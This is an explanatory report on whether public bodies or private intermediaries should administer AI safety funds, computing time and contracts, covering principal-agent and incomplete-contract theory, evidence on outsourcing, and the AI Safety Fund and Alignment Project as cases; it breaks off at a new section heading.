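# Public or Private Administration of AI Funds, Computing Time and Contracts

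## What does it mean to administer AI money, computing time and contracts?

Governments, AI companies and philanthropists set aside resources for purposes that the AI market serves poorly, such as AI safety research, chips for university scientists who cannot afford them, and AI tools for public services. These resources may be cash, compute (hours on the specialised chips that train and run AI models), cloud credits (prepaid vouchers for a company's computing services), a public share in a company's profits, or a government contract. The administrator is the organisation that runs such a programme day to day.

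Some administrators are accountable public bodies, which exist under law and answer to a legislature, public auditors and courts. Others are private intermediaries, which are companies, charities or consortia outside government that stand between the source of a resource and its recipients. The choice between them affects who can challenge a decision and may affect whether the programme outlives its founders.

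### Five tasks

Grants are the easiest case to start from, because governments have written the procedure down. *The Grant Lifecycle*, a guide on the US federal government's grants portal, runs from planning a programme and announcing it, through screening and reviewing applications, to notifying the winner, paying, reading reports, auditing and closing the award. With the steps grouped a little differently, so that they also fit computing time and contracts, the work comes to five tasks:

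1. Holding the resource: keeping the money in an account, owning or reserving the chips, or having the budget and the legal authority to buy.
2. Choosing recipients: writing the rules of entry, judging the applications or bids, and deciding.
3. Delivering: paying the grant, opening the computing account, or signing the contract and getting the service to the offices that need it.
4. Checking use: reading reports, visiting, auditing, and finding out whether the supplier's product works.
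5. Renewing or ending: extending the arrangement, letting it lapse, or cutting it off early.

One organisation does not have to do all five. OpenAI put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, a research fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute created. The institute chooses which projects to fund, and a nonprofit, Renaissance Philanthropy, supports the administration of the grant. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's money does not influence the existing selection process.

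Computing time is harder than cash to separate from its donor. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lists $20 million in Microsoft cloud credits among the contributions to the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers computing time. The credits may belong to the programme, but Microsoft still owns the machines, so part of the "holding" stays with the donor. A public official can choose which researcher gets the credits, but the researcher can spend them only with Microsoft, on the services it chooses to offer.

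### The range of administrators

The most direct option is a government department or agency whose own officials do the work. A less direct option is an arm's-length body, which spends public money but stays outside ministers' daily control. The UK government's guidance *Public bodies* sorts these bodies into three types. An executive agency, such as the Met Office, is legally part of a department. A non-departmental public body, such as the Environment Agency, is separate from any department but works within a framework that ministers set. A non-ministerial department, such as the energy regulator Ofgem, has civil servants and usually its own accounts but no minister of its own.

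Governments use arm's-length bodies either because a decision should be kept away from politicians or because the job needs outside expertise, according to the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office (2021). It reported that the UK's arm's-length bodies spent around £265 billion in 2018–19 and had just under 300,000 staff. They range from an education funding agency with roughly £56.9 billion a year to a Parole Board with £16.5 million. However independent they are, all of them are responsible to Parliament for their use of public funds, according to the government's guidance *Setting Up a New Arm's-Length Body*.

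A university can also operate a programme under a government award. The San Diego Supercomputer Center, with a partner centre in Texas, leads the new operations centre that NSF is establishing for its computing programme. Both centres belong to state universities, so they are not private, but they are outside the federal government and answer to NSF under the terms of an award.

Other administrators have no public status. The AI Safety Fund, which provides more than $10 million for safety and security research, has had two of these. According to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, an independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, first administered the money. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it would close, and the Forum took over. The Forum is an industry association whose founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) are also among the fund's donors. The last type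 of administrator is the commercial contractor, a firm that a government pays to run part of a programme.

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a third kind of governance besides public and private, in which the communities that produce and depend on a resource govern it themselves, as data cooperatives do.

It also helps to keep apart who supplies the money and who controls it, since people tend to assume that the two go together. All four combinations exist:

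| | Publicly run | Privately run |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | An agency awards its own research grants | A nonprofit receives a federal grant and divides it among smaller groups |
| Private money | OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | The AI Safety Fund |

The top right-hand cell is common enough that US grant rules have a name for the organisation in the middle, a "pass-through entity".

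### Why handing over the job creates a problem

In each of these arrangements, one party asks another to act for it. Economists call the first party the principal and the second the agent. Guston (1996), in *Principal-agent theory and the structure of science policy*, applied these terms to science policy as a whole, asking how people who are not scientists get scientists to do what citizens have decided.

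As Braun and Guston (2003) explain in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, the principal typically has money but lacks the skill to do the job. A minister with $10 million for AI safety cannot judge a proof in complexity theory, so the minister pays people who can. This difference in knowledge causes two problems. Before the deal, the minister cannot tell which lab is best, and weak labs have an incentive to look strong, a problem called adverse selection. After the deal, the minister cannot see whether the lab is doing its best, which is called moral hazard.

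A funding body between the minister and the applicants eases both troubles, because its staff know the field and can compare applicants more easily than a minister could. But it adds a second delegation, with its own gap in knowledge. *Who Governs Intermediary Agencies* (Braun 1993) compared such bodies in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and argued that the usual two-party picture leaves out the recipients. A funding body needs scientists to advise it, review for it and do the research, so it depends on the people it is supposed to choose among. Braun and Guston thought that scientists' interests had seemed to capture research councils after the Second World War, and that by 2003 political interests were increasingly capturing them.

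The principal, the party with the money, can also cheat. Braun and Guston point out that researchers often overlook this possibility, though a principal may have reasons not to hand over everything it agreed to. An AI company that promised five years of credits and withdrew them after two would be cheating, just as a grantee who neglected the work would be.

One of the studies that Braun and Guston review, by the Dutch researcher Barend van der Meulen, models the relationship as a game in which the funder either trusts or monitors and the researcher either complies or slacks. If the funder trusts, the researcher can gain by slacking, which gives the funder a reason to monitor. Under monitoring the researcher does better to comply, and the funder can then save the cost of monitoring by going back to trust. Because one side can always gain by changing its choice, the game has no stable Nash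 equilibrium. Long-term dealings can make the relationship stable, and van der Meulen found four things that help: a funding agency that balances the two sides, peer review, agreement on the goals of policy, and competition among the researchers.

The number of parties also affects how much room an agent has to slack. An agent has less room when several compete for the same job, and more when it answers to several principals. The administrator of a pooled fund with a dozen backers has more room, for example, because backers who want different things will find it hard to discipline the administrator together.

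### Accountability, durability and state capacity

Monitoring by the funder is only one kind of check. People who want more usually call for "accountability", but they use the word for almost anything good about government, so it needs a definition. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, limits it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and explain it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a parliament, a court, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist.

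A web page that lists every grant makes an administrator transparent, but under Bovens's definition the administrator is accountable only when a particular forum examines the list and can make the administrator answer for it. Public consultation does not qualify either, because it comes before the decision and obliges nobody to justify the decision afterwards. For Bovens, consequences need only be possible. They can be as mild as bad publicity, and the forum need not impose them itself. Many audit offices can only expose waste, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the agency.

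The forum also need not be the principal. A court can strike down an agency's actions even though it never gave the agency its money. This distinction matters for private intermediaries because a charity can be thoroughly accountable to its donors and not at all to applicants or the public. A claim that an administrator is accountable is therefore incomplete unless it says to whom. Oversight is the same relationship from the forum's side, meaning the power to see what an administrator did, demand reasons, and correct or sanction it.

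Durability is how long a programme keeps doing its original job after its founders, its funders or the governing party change. The programme and its administrator can have different lifespans. The AI Safety Fund survived the closure of its administrator, the Meridian Institute, although the Frontier Model Forum now reserves the remaining money for narrowly scoped projects on urgent bottlenecks. It is debatable whether the fund is still doing its original job of expanding the field. A programme can lose its purpose but keep its name, so counting surviving programmes by name would miss the change.

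*AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (Pahlka 2024) defines state capacity as "the ability of a government to achieve its policy goals". This ability depends on staff, skill, money and authority, so legal power alone is not enough. Pahlka gives the example of Jack Cable, who beat 600 other security researchers in a 2017 Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software. The Pentagon's digital team urged him to apply for a job, but a human resources officer could not match the programming tools on his résumé to the wording of the job description and rejected him in the first round. Although the department had the budget and a willing candidate, it took repeated interventions by senior officials to get him hired.

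Pahlka also sees a tension with accountability. She says government technologists spend far more time reporting on their work and seeking approval for it than doing it. Each check may be reasonable on its own, but they all take up the time of the same few people.

### One grant, two administrators

Suppose a university lab wants $1 million to test whether monitoring software can catch an AI model that hides its intentions. The money could come from a US federal agency that works like NSF, or from a charity that spends donations from AI companies.

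The first task is to hold the money. Congress appropriates the agency's money and can attach conditions to it, so legislators can object before the agency spends anything. In May 2026, for example, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed sweeping changes to the rules for all federal grants, and in September Congress used a stopgap funding law to stop OMB from finalising them through December 11, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). The block has been only partly effective. In November, more than 100 organisations complained to Congress that NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules that mirror the delayed ones, as Inside Higher Ed reported in *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026). The charity keeps its million in a bank account on terms agreed with its donors. Those donors and the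 charity's board can object to how it uses the money, and a state attorney general can step in over fraud or misuse, but a citizen who would prefer a different use has no forum in which to object.

The gap between the agency and the charity is widest in choosing whom to fund. If the agency turns the lab down, the lead researcher receives an explanation and the reviewers' comments, word for word but without their names, under NSF's *Non-Award Decisions and Transactions*. The researcher must first ask programme staff to clarify, and can then ask an assistant director to reconsider. That request must be made within 90 days of the refusal, and the researcher should normally have an answer 45 days later. The university can then appeal to the deputy director, whose decision is final. There is no hearing, and NSF does not promise an award even where it finds that it made an error. The procedure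 also excludes several kinds of proposal, including the rapid-response grants that a fast-moving field might want. This right is limited, but the charity's rejected applicants have none unless the charity chose to create one.

Under pending rules, senior officials could also object to a project. OMB's proposal would require senior appointees to review every discretionary award before an agency issues it, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion* (2026). FASEB's *Washington Update* (2026), a biology federation's newsletter, describes a similar leadership review in NSF's own draft. A project that the expert reviewers liked could then fail on political grounds. The charity faces a similar risk, since a company that dislikes a project critical of its models can complain to the director without anyone outside finding out.

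For delivery, the agency settles the legal terms, pays the money, and applies federal rules on which costs the lab may charge to the grant. The charity could write a shorter agreement and send the whole sum at once. If either pays late, the university can complain under the terms it signed, but the public has little to say about it.

Labs face almost the same checks from a government agency as from a charity. Either administrator can demand financial and scientific reports, send visitors and ask for an audit. The two differ in who oversees them. Inspectors general and Congress's own auditors can examine how the agency ran the award, publish their findings and present them to the legislators who control next year's budget. The charity's oversight comes from its board, its donors and the accountant it hires. The charity also files a yearly tax return that anyone can read, but the public has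 no right to an explanation.

The last task is to renew or end the award. Neither administrator has to give the lab a second $1 million, but ending an award early is more serious because the lab has already hired people. FASEB reports that NSF's draft would allow termination for "changes in priorities". At present, a lab that loses a federal grant midway has some rights of appeal within the agency. Wiley's lawyers read OMB's proposal as removing those rights where the agency ends an award at its own discretion. That would leave the courts as the main recourse, but going to court over $1 million is slow, and a small lab may have broken up before a judge rules. If a charity ends the award, the university can rely only on its contract, which may let the charity stop paying on 30 days' notice.

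## When does economic theory favour a public body over a private one?

Economists call a contract incomplete when it cannot specify every quality or event that matters, so somebody must decide what it leaves open. For example, a charity's contract with a university can set the notice period for ending a grant, but no contract can specify how carefully the charity reads the next round of applications. If a government could write down everything it wanted, it could get the same result from a contractor as from its own staff. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) therefore built their model in *The Proper Scope of Government* around who decides what the contract leaves open.

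In one economic model, the owner of the facility that provides a service decides whatever the contract leaves open. "Owner" here means whoever controls the facility. If a government owns a prison building but sells a firm the right to run it for five years, the firm counts as the owner for those years. *Is public ownership or privatisation better* (2025) distinguishes ownership from access, and sets out a theory on which private ownership of productive property is not a problem if access to it is broadly equal. Both distinctions matter for computing programmes, because the chips often belong to a company that neither pays for the programme nor uses it.

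### The model

A manager runs a facility for a government and can put effort into cutting costs and into raising quality. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on raising quality produces a gain of β(i), net of the cost of carrying out the improvement. Effort is measured in dollars, so e and i are also what it costs the manager. The government and the manager can both see what the manager has done, but neither could prove it in court, so the contract covers neither kind of effort.

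The total gain to everyone, or surplus, is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i. It is largest when one more dollar of the manager's effort brings exactly one more dollar of benefit. In the conditions below, a prime, as in c′, means the extra benefit from the last dollar of effort.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on raising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private contractor | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
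| Public employee | (λ/2) [c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

A private contractor controls the facility and can cut costs without anyone's approval. The contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the loss in quality, so b′ does not appear in the contractor's first condition. To be paid for an improvement, however, the contractor has to negotiate a new price, because the government is the only customer and will not pay for an extra it never ordered. The model assumes that the two sides split the gain equally, which is the source of the ½.

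A public employee needs permission to make either kind of change. The employee and the government therefore bargain over the gain after subtracting any loss of quality, so the employee has no reason to propose a saving that does more harm than good. But the employee's share is small, because the government could hire somebody else and still keep part of the benefit of the employee's ideas. The two sides split only the fraction that the government would lose, λ. The employee's share therefore ranges from nothing, when the ideas work just as well without the employee (λ = 0), to half the gain, when nobody could replace the employee (λ = 1).

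The contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality too little, while the public employee does too little of both. Costs are therefore always lower under the contractor. Quality could be higher or lower, because the contractor has more reason to make cuts that damage it but also, unless λ is 1, more reason to improve it.

### A worked example

Suppose a government wants somebody to run a programme that gives researchers computing time. All amounts are in units of $100,000. Cost cutting saves 4√e, quality improvements are worth 4√i, and a public employee would get a quarter of any net gain (so λ is ½). Cost cutting also lowers quality by 3√e, so each dollar saved destroys 75 cents' worth of quality.

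The contractor adds effort to cut costs until c′(e) = 2/√e = 1, which gives e = 4. It spends $400,000 of effort to save $800,000, a gain of $400,000 for the contractor. But quality falls by $600,000, so society is $200,000 worse off. On the quality side, the contractor puts in $100,000 of effort and produces an improvement worth $400,000, a net gain of $300,000. Together, the two sides leave a surplus of 1.00, or $100,000.

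The public employee hardly cuts costs, spending about $1,600 of effort on it. The employee spends just $25,000 of effort on quality, which produces an improvement worth $200,000. The surplus is still 1.86 because the employee avoids the harmful cuts.

If cost cutting lowers quality by only √e, or 25 cents for each dollar saved, the ranking reverses:

| Quality loss | Who runs it | e | i | Total surplus |
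|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3√e | Social optimum | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 3√e | Private contractor | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3√e | Public employee | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.86 |
| √e | Social optimum | 2.25 | 4 | 6.25 |
| √e | Private contractor | 4 | 1 | 5.00 |
| √e | Public employee | 0.14 | 0.25 | 2.73 |

With these numbers, the two arrangements tie when each dollar saved destroys about 63 cents of quality. The public employee falls well short of the optimum in both cases, so even where public administration is the better choice it may look sluggish. (Hart and colleagues assume that quality loss speeds up as cost cutting goes on, which a square root does not do. The conditions in the first table still pick out the right answers, because the net saving flattens out.)

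More generally, a public body is clearly better in the model when the harm from cost cutting nearly equals the savings and the contractor has no real advantage in improving quality, either because there is little to improve or because public employees are hard to replace. A private contractor is clearly better when cost cutting does little harm. It is also better when there is little to cut and public employees have weak incentives.

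### "Quality" in grants and computing time

A government that contracts out a grant programme can specify the number of awards, the days until a decision and the share of money that goes on overheads. It would struggle to specify that reviewers must understand the proposals, or that staff should back a strange idea from an unknown researcher when the idea is good. An administrator looking for savings could therefore use fewer or more junior reviewers, or favour famous labs because they take less time to vet, without breaching the contract.

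A contract for computing time can cover the hours delivered, the type of chip and how often the system is down, but it can less easily cover whether staff help newcomers get their code running. An administrator paid by the hour delivered would profit most from experienced teams that use huge blocks of time and never call the help desk. Hart and colleagues describe the same worry about private schools, which might turn away children who are expensive to teach while keeping to the letter of their contracts.

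Writing a longer contract helps less than one might expect. The American Correctional Association publishes 463 standards for adult prisons, but most require a prison to have a written rule on some subject without specifying what the rule must say. Hart and colleagues found that prison contracts were vague about the use of force and the quality of guards, which critics of private prisons worry about most. When Tennessee compared one private prison with two public ones, it rated all three highly. Yet over fifteen months the private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at the public prisons. Three prisons are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the state warned that the prisons may have reported injuries differently.

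Hart and colleagues conclude that private firms should make weapons. A badly made missile is dangerous, but a government can specify how the missile must perform and then test it, and it has a strong need for new designs. The case for public provision therefore depends on how much harm a contractor could do without breaking the contract, which may be much less than the total harm that bad work could do. By this reasoning, a government can more safely contract out the running of machines, whose performance it can measure, than the choice of research projects.

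Competition, which is separate from ownership, can also protect quality. If researchers could spend their cloud credits with any of several companies, a company that let its service slip would lose users. School vouchers work on the same principle, and Hart and colleagues think this kind of competition strengthens the case for private provision. It works only if users can judge quality and switch providers, and a researcher whose credits are good only at Microsoft cannot switch.

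### Should control go to whoever cares most?

The contractor in this model cares only about money, but many private intermediaries are charities, whose staff often took the job because they believe in the cause. *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2001) studies the case where both parties care about the result, though not equally.

In their example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to an educational charity, which has cash but does not know how to improve schools. The improvement is worth making because its total value of 6 exceeds its cost, but the parties cannot write a contract about it, so they can bargain only after the government has spent its money.

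If the government owns the school, it has no bargaining power at that point, because everyone knows it will finish the job anyway. Finishing is worth 1 to it and stopping is worth nothing. The charity therefore gets its 5 without paying. The government foresees this and will not spend 2 to get 1, so nobody improves the school.

Now suppose the charity owns the school but cannot finish the improvement without the government. If they disagree, both get nothing, so they split the 6 evenly. The government spends 2 and receives 3, so it gains 1. The school improves because the party that cares more about it owns it, even though the other party does all the investing.

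Besley and Ghatak prove that, in a wide range of cases where both parties invest, the party that values a public good most should control it, whoever has the better technology. This differs from the usual result for private firms, where a sole investor should be the owner. Besley and Ghatak's result depends on ownership being hard to transfer. Otherwise the charity could hand the school over once the government had invested, collect its full 5, and leave the government with 1. A government that expected this would not invest.

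Besley and Ghatak also consider a for-profit firm whose only benefit from the project is payment. Such a firm should have control only if its investment matters much more than the government's, which in practice means that it has expertise the government lacks. Joint control, where neither side can go ahead without the other, can be best when the party that cares less about the project has the more important investment to make.

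Their result weakens the case for public bodies when the alternative is a charity. In the worked example with serious damage, a charity that counts half of any quality loss as its own loss would put about $156,000 of effort into cutting costs instead of $400,000. Even if it put no more effort into quality than a firm would, the surplus would be about 2.7, compared with 1.9 for the public employee. However, the charity must really care about quality, which is hard to observe from outside, especially when an organisation that wants control has a strong incentive to say it cares.

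Two parties can also care about the same cause but want different things from it. Besley and Ghatak give the example of a religious charity that runs a school. The government values the hours spent on mathematics but may place no value on those spent on religion. If the two parties' preferences differ enough, giving control to the one that cares most may no longer be best. This problem is especially serious with AI companies, which might value safety research highly and still prefer research that makes their products easier to sell over research that shows they are dangerous.

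### Tasks that need probity

Williamson (1999), in *Public and Private Bureaucracies*, asks why almost nobody wants to privatise foreign affairs. His answer is that the work requires probity, meaning loyalty and rectitude in carrying it out. A president has to be able to trust the foreign ministry's reports, other governments have to believe that the ministry speaks for the country, and the staff have to stay faithful to the mission when a shortcut would be convenient. A fine cannot make up for a failure of probity, because the damage can put the whole system at risk.

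Williamson then defends some of the features people dislike most about bureaucracies: flat pay, extensive rules, secure jobs, and the return of unspent money to the treasury each year. These features make people slower and lazier, but they also mean that nobody in the ministry gets richer by slanting a report or skipping a check. In the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model, the weak incentives of public employees are mostly a drawback, whereas Williamson sees them as partly deliberate.

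Williamson thinks a private firm could copy the ministry's written rules but would not get the same results. The firm's owners keep whatever it saves, so managers will tend to promote people who save money, even if the written rules on promotion are the same as the ministry's. Its board will also want to choose the chief executive, a choice the president and the legislature need to make. Close regulation would make the firm more like a public agency, but it would add another layer of officials between the president and the people doing the work.

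Hart and colleagues think the problem with a private foreign ministry is that it would charge the government for each change of policy. Williamson replies that this covers only one step. Somebody has to notice that the world has changed, work out the options, carry out the decision and correct it afterwards, and the government needs honest work at every step. An agency that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position, because ministers cannot redo the tests and rely on what the testers tell them.

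Most public tasks need less probity than diplomacy. Williamson would buy office supplies on the open market, and he puts tax collection and prisons somewhere in the middle. He doubts that a public agency is better than a private one at the routine work of paying broad benefits such as Social Security, where the rules settle who gets what. Payments to narrow groups are more political, and he would keep those closer to elected officials. A flat payment to every citizen would resemble Social Security, while hand-picked research grants need more judgement and so more probity.

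The theory is weak because probity is vague. Williamson admits this, and also that one can always invent a new hazard to explain why governments do what they do. Dagdeviren and Robertson, who tested his ideas on water and sanitation, object that he treats public administration as a last resort and that the framework behind this advice is underdeveloped. Without a way to measure probity, his theory can explain why a task is public more easily than it can predict which tasks should be.

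### What happened when governments contracted out

The clearest prediction of the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model, that private contractors have lower costs, is poorly supported in the services that researchers have studied most. In *Is private production of public services cheaper than public production?*, Bel, Fageda and Warner (2010) ran a meta-regression on all the econometric studies of water distribution and rubbish collection, treating each study's result as a data point and looking for what explains the differences. They found no systematic support for lower costs under private production. This counts against Hart and colleagues' use of rubbish collection as a straightforward case for private firms.

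*Water Privatization Does Not Yield Cost Savings* (Warner, 2011) describes the 17 water studies in more detail. The American ones each compared between 86 and 319 municipalities. Most of the 17 studies found no difference in cost. Only three found private production cheaper, and all three were American studies from the 1970s and 1980s. The team also found statistical signs of publication bias towards studies that reported savings. Warner wrote for a book that campaigns for public water, but the meta-regression appeared in an academic journal.

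A lack of competition is one likely reason for the missing savings. In a 2007 survey, American local governments had on average fewer than one alternative supplier for water distribution. A contractor with no rivals can keep what it saves, so its lower costs may not reduce the city's bill. Warner also reports that, among local governments that took contracted services back in-house, 61% cited poor quality and 52% cited a lack of savings.

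Contracting out looks better for other services. *Is Contracting out of Public Services still the Great Panacea?*, a systematic review of 49 studies from 2000 to 2014, found that savings had fallen over time and were much larger in technical services than in social services. This difference between services makes sense, since a city can check whether a road is clean more easily than whether a child is well looked after.

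Lower costs are worth little if quality also falls, but quality is harder to study because private providers may get easier or harder cases. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022) avoid this problem in *The Quality and Efficiency Between Public and Private Firms* by studying ambulances in Stockholm, where patients are assigned to public or private ones almost at random. The private ambulances cost less and did better on what the contract measured, such as response time, but their patients had a 1.4% higher risk of dying within three years, or about 420 extra deaths a year. The firms seem to have saved money by employing less qualified crews. This result is very close to what the model predicts, and the near-random assignment makes it the strongest single piece of evidence for the model.

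By contrast, *Privatization and quality* (Bergman, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) found that death rates fell when Swedish municipalities opened elderly care to private providers. The study used data from 1990 to 2009 to compare municipalities that did this with those that did not, and used a further comparison to remove unrelated trends. The model can explain this too, because a contractor may also have more reason to improve quality, and opening the market brought competition as well as private ownership. But because it can explain both results, it gives limited guidance unless somebody can tell in advance which one to expect.

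The best available guide to choosing between a public and a private body is how hard the contract is to write. *Outsourcing Public Services* (Andersson, Jordahl and Josephson, 2019) sorted services by this measure and found that outsourcing did rather well on cost and quality where contracts were easy to write. Results were mixed for services with hard-to-write contracts, with most of the evidence favouring public provision. An earlier review, Andersson and Jordahl (2011), was more favourable to outsourced prisons and fire services, and found that competition mattered about as much as ownership. It found the worst problems in credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards, with residential care for young people as the main example.

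Research grant selection looks a lot like a credence good. A funder can see how its chosen projects turned out, but not what the rejected ones would have achieved, so it may never learn that its administrator chose badly. For services like this, the evidence tends to favour public provision. The comparison is indirect, since the studies cover ambulances, care homes and water pipes, and the private provider is usually a firm rather than a charity.

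### When the government is incompetent or self-interested

In the basic Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model, the official in charge shares society's goals and can recognise when a cost saving would be harmful. Real officials may lack the time or skill to recognise harmful savings, or may have other goals.

Hart and colleagues argue that corrupt politicians will privatise too much. In their model, a firm expects up to half the surplus from owning a facility, so it will pay a bribe of up to that amount to get it. Someone who wants to be the public manager will pay nothing, because the government could replace them before they had signed anything. Patronage, meaning jobs and high wages for political supporters, leads to too little privatisation, because public jobs are easier to hand out than jobs at a contractor. A reformer therefore needs to know which problem is worse in their country.

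Laziness among officials counts against contracting out, because a careless official can lock the government into a bad deal for years. In 1995 a riot broke out at a New Jersey immigration detention centre that the company ESMOR ran for the federal government. ESMOR had won the contract with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired former warehouse guards, which the contract turned out to allow, and failed to give them the training it required. The immigration service had staff on site but did not do what it could to enforce the contract.

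*State Versus Private Ownership* (Shleifer 1998) makes the strongest argument for the private side. Shleifer, who co-wrote the original model, argues that a government can pursue many social goals through contracts and regulation without owning anything. That requires officials who can write a good contract and hold a supplier to it. If better purchasing can fix the quality problem, the case for public provision is weaker. *Procure Better*, a research project led by Tyrefors, is testing this in Stockholm, where the authorities changed the requirements and brought more expertise to the bidding for ambulance services.

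Economists also disagree about why public employees have weak incentives. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* points out that Hart and colleagues simply assume that public managers are easier to replace. Its own explanation is that public managers lack control rights and have soft budgets, meaning that the government will cover their overspending. If this is right, making public managers harder to fire would do little to strengthen their incentives.

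The benefits of public control also depend on the officials who exercise it. An official with the power to block harmful cost cuts can also block useful projects, as political appointees might do under the White House's proposed grant rules. Besley and Ghatak similarly allow that giving control to a charity can bring the result closer to what citizens want if the government values a public good less than its citizens do. If the government already values the good about right, an overzealous charity may provide too much.

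Finally, the Hart–Shleifer–Vishny model assumes that a government pays for the service, but much of the money for AI safety comes from companies and philanthropists. If an AI company pays a nonprofit to run a research fund, the nonprofit has to negotiate with the company over any improvement, so it has a reason to improve whatever the company values. If the public would benefit from research that the company would rather not see, neither the company nor the nonprofit has a reason to pay for it.

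## Who picks the recipients when AI safety research money is pooled?

Donors sometimes pool their AI safety money in one programme and let a single administrator run the competition for it. Each donor then doesn't have to hire its own reviewers, and researchers don't have to write a separate application for every donor, but the donors give up some control over who gets the money.

Funders give up different amounts of control over the choice of recipients in three programmes. A nonprofit ran the AI Safety Fund at first, and an industry association later took over. In the Alignment Project, a UK government institute spends company money alongside its own. In Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, NSF distributed philanthropic money.

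### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with philanthropists including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. Earlier that year, the companies had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report flaws in their models. They presented the fund as one way of keeping that promise, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*.

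The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that also worked on subjects such as climate and public health, managed the fund. Its advisory committee was to include independent experts, experienced grantmakers and experts from AI companies. Meridian also planned to draw on the technical expertise of the Forum's member companies (Meridian Institute, *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, 2023). The plan therefore gave company staff an advisory role from the start, although the Forum called the administration independent.

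The first round, in 2024, had no open competition. Meridian approached researchers itself and paid only for work on models that companies had already deployed, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. With support from one of those early grants, the nonprofit SecureBio wrote 322 questions that test whether a model can help somebody troubleshoot experiments on viruses. AI companies' safety teams, regulators and academics can use the test.

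Open calls followed in November 2024. The AI Safety Fund's *Cybersecurity AI Research* (2024) offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects lasting up to a year. Evaluators scored proposals on eight criteria, from feasibility to ethics. Applicants had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy and confirm in advance that they could sign the standard grant agreement. The fund also promised that it was independent of its donors and that criticising them would not disqualify anyone.

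Applications closed on 20 January 2025, and the fund's administrator then ran out of money. Meridian Institute (2025) announced on 12 May that it was winding down, a month before the date the Forum gives. It blamed a decline in upcoming work and the funding climate for American nonprofits, and it laid off most of its staff. Its financial problems came from its wider business, and the fund's own money was not lost.

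The Forum took over, and in December 2025 it announced 11 recipients, who had received more than $5 million in total. It had chosen them from over 100 proposals in a review that Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* calls rigorous. The Forum did not name the reviewers or explain how much of the selection had been done before Meridian closed. At least two of the 11, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had already built tests of biological risk with the fund's support, according to the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*.

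Under Meridian, the AI Safety Fund advertised its distance from its donors. Its managers instead praised the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" in the notice of the transfer, which survives in an unofficial copy of the fund's website. No independent organisation now stands between the donor companies and the choice of recipients, though this does not prove that the companies make the choice.

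### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of a government department, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, including $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) from OpenAI. The project has 15 backers besides the institute, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, the Australian government and several charities.

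The institute runs one competition, but the backers have only partly pooled their money. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, projects funded by the institute get a standard, non-negotiable agreement, while other funders may set different terms. The Alignment Project is therefore partly a common fund and partly a common shortlist from which separate funders can choose. Separate scoring reduces the freedom that an administrator gains from having many backers.

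Selection had two stages. Researchers first sent a short outline, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 outlines from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to improve its proposal with a "research sponsor". Sponsors would probably want the proposals they had worked on to win, so a panel that did not include them made the final assessment. Sixty projects won, about 7% of all applications and nearly 60% of the shortlist.

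Winners are paid monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones, though the institute may pay in advance in exceptional cases. Payment in arrears protects the taxpayer, but a small nonprofit first has to cover a month's salaries from other funds. At the end of the project, the institute's team checks a final report against what the researchers agreed to deliver.

In February, the government promised in its press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the Alignment Project's second round would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that applications were closed and that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. The notice gave no reason, but directed researchers to the institute's other grants. One of these, the Challenge Fund, had a maximum of £200,000, a fifth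 of the Alignment Project's usual maximum.

Canada contributes to the Alignment Project through a charity, CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), which runs the research programme of the government's AI safety institute. According to CIFAR, the institute offered the project up to $1 million, for Canadian research only. The money passes from a Canadian public body to the charity, then through a British competition to a laboratory in Canada. Using an established research charity can save a new institute from having to build a grants office. But a Canadian legislator who wanted to know why a Canadian team had lost would have to trace the decision through the institute, the charity and the British competition. Restricting the money to Canadian research also limits the pooling, since a Canadian project could win ahead of a better one from elsewhere.

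### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

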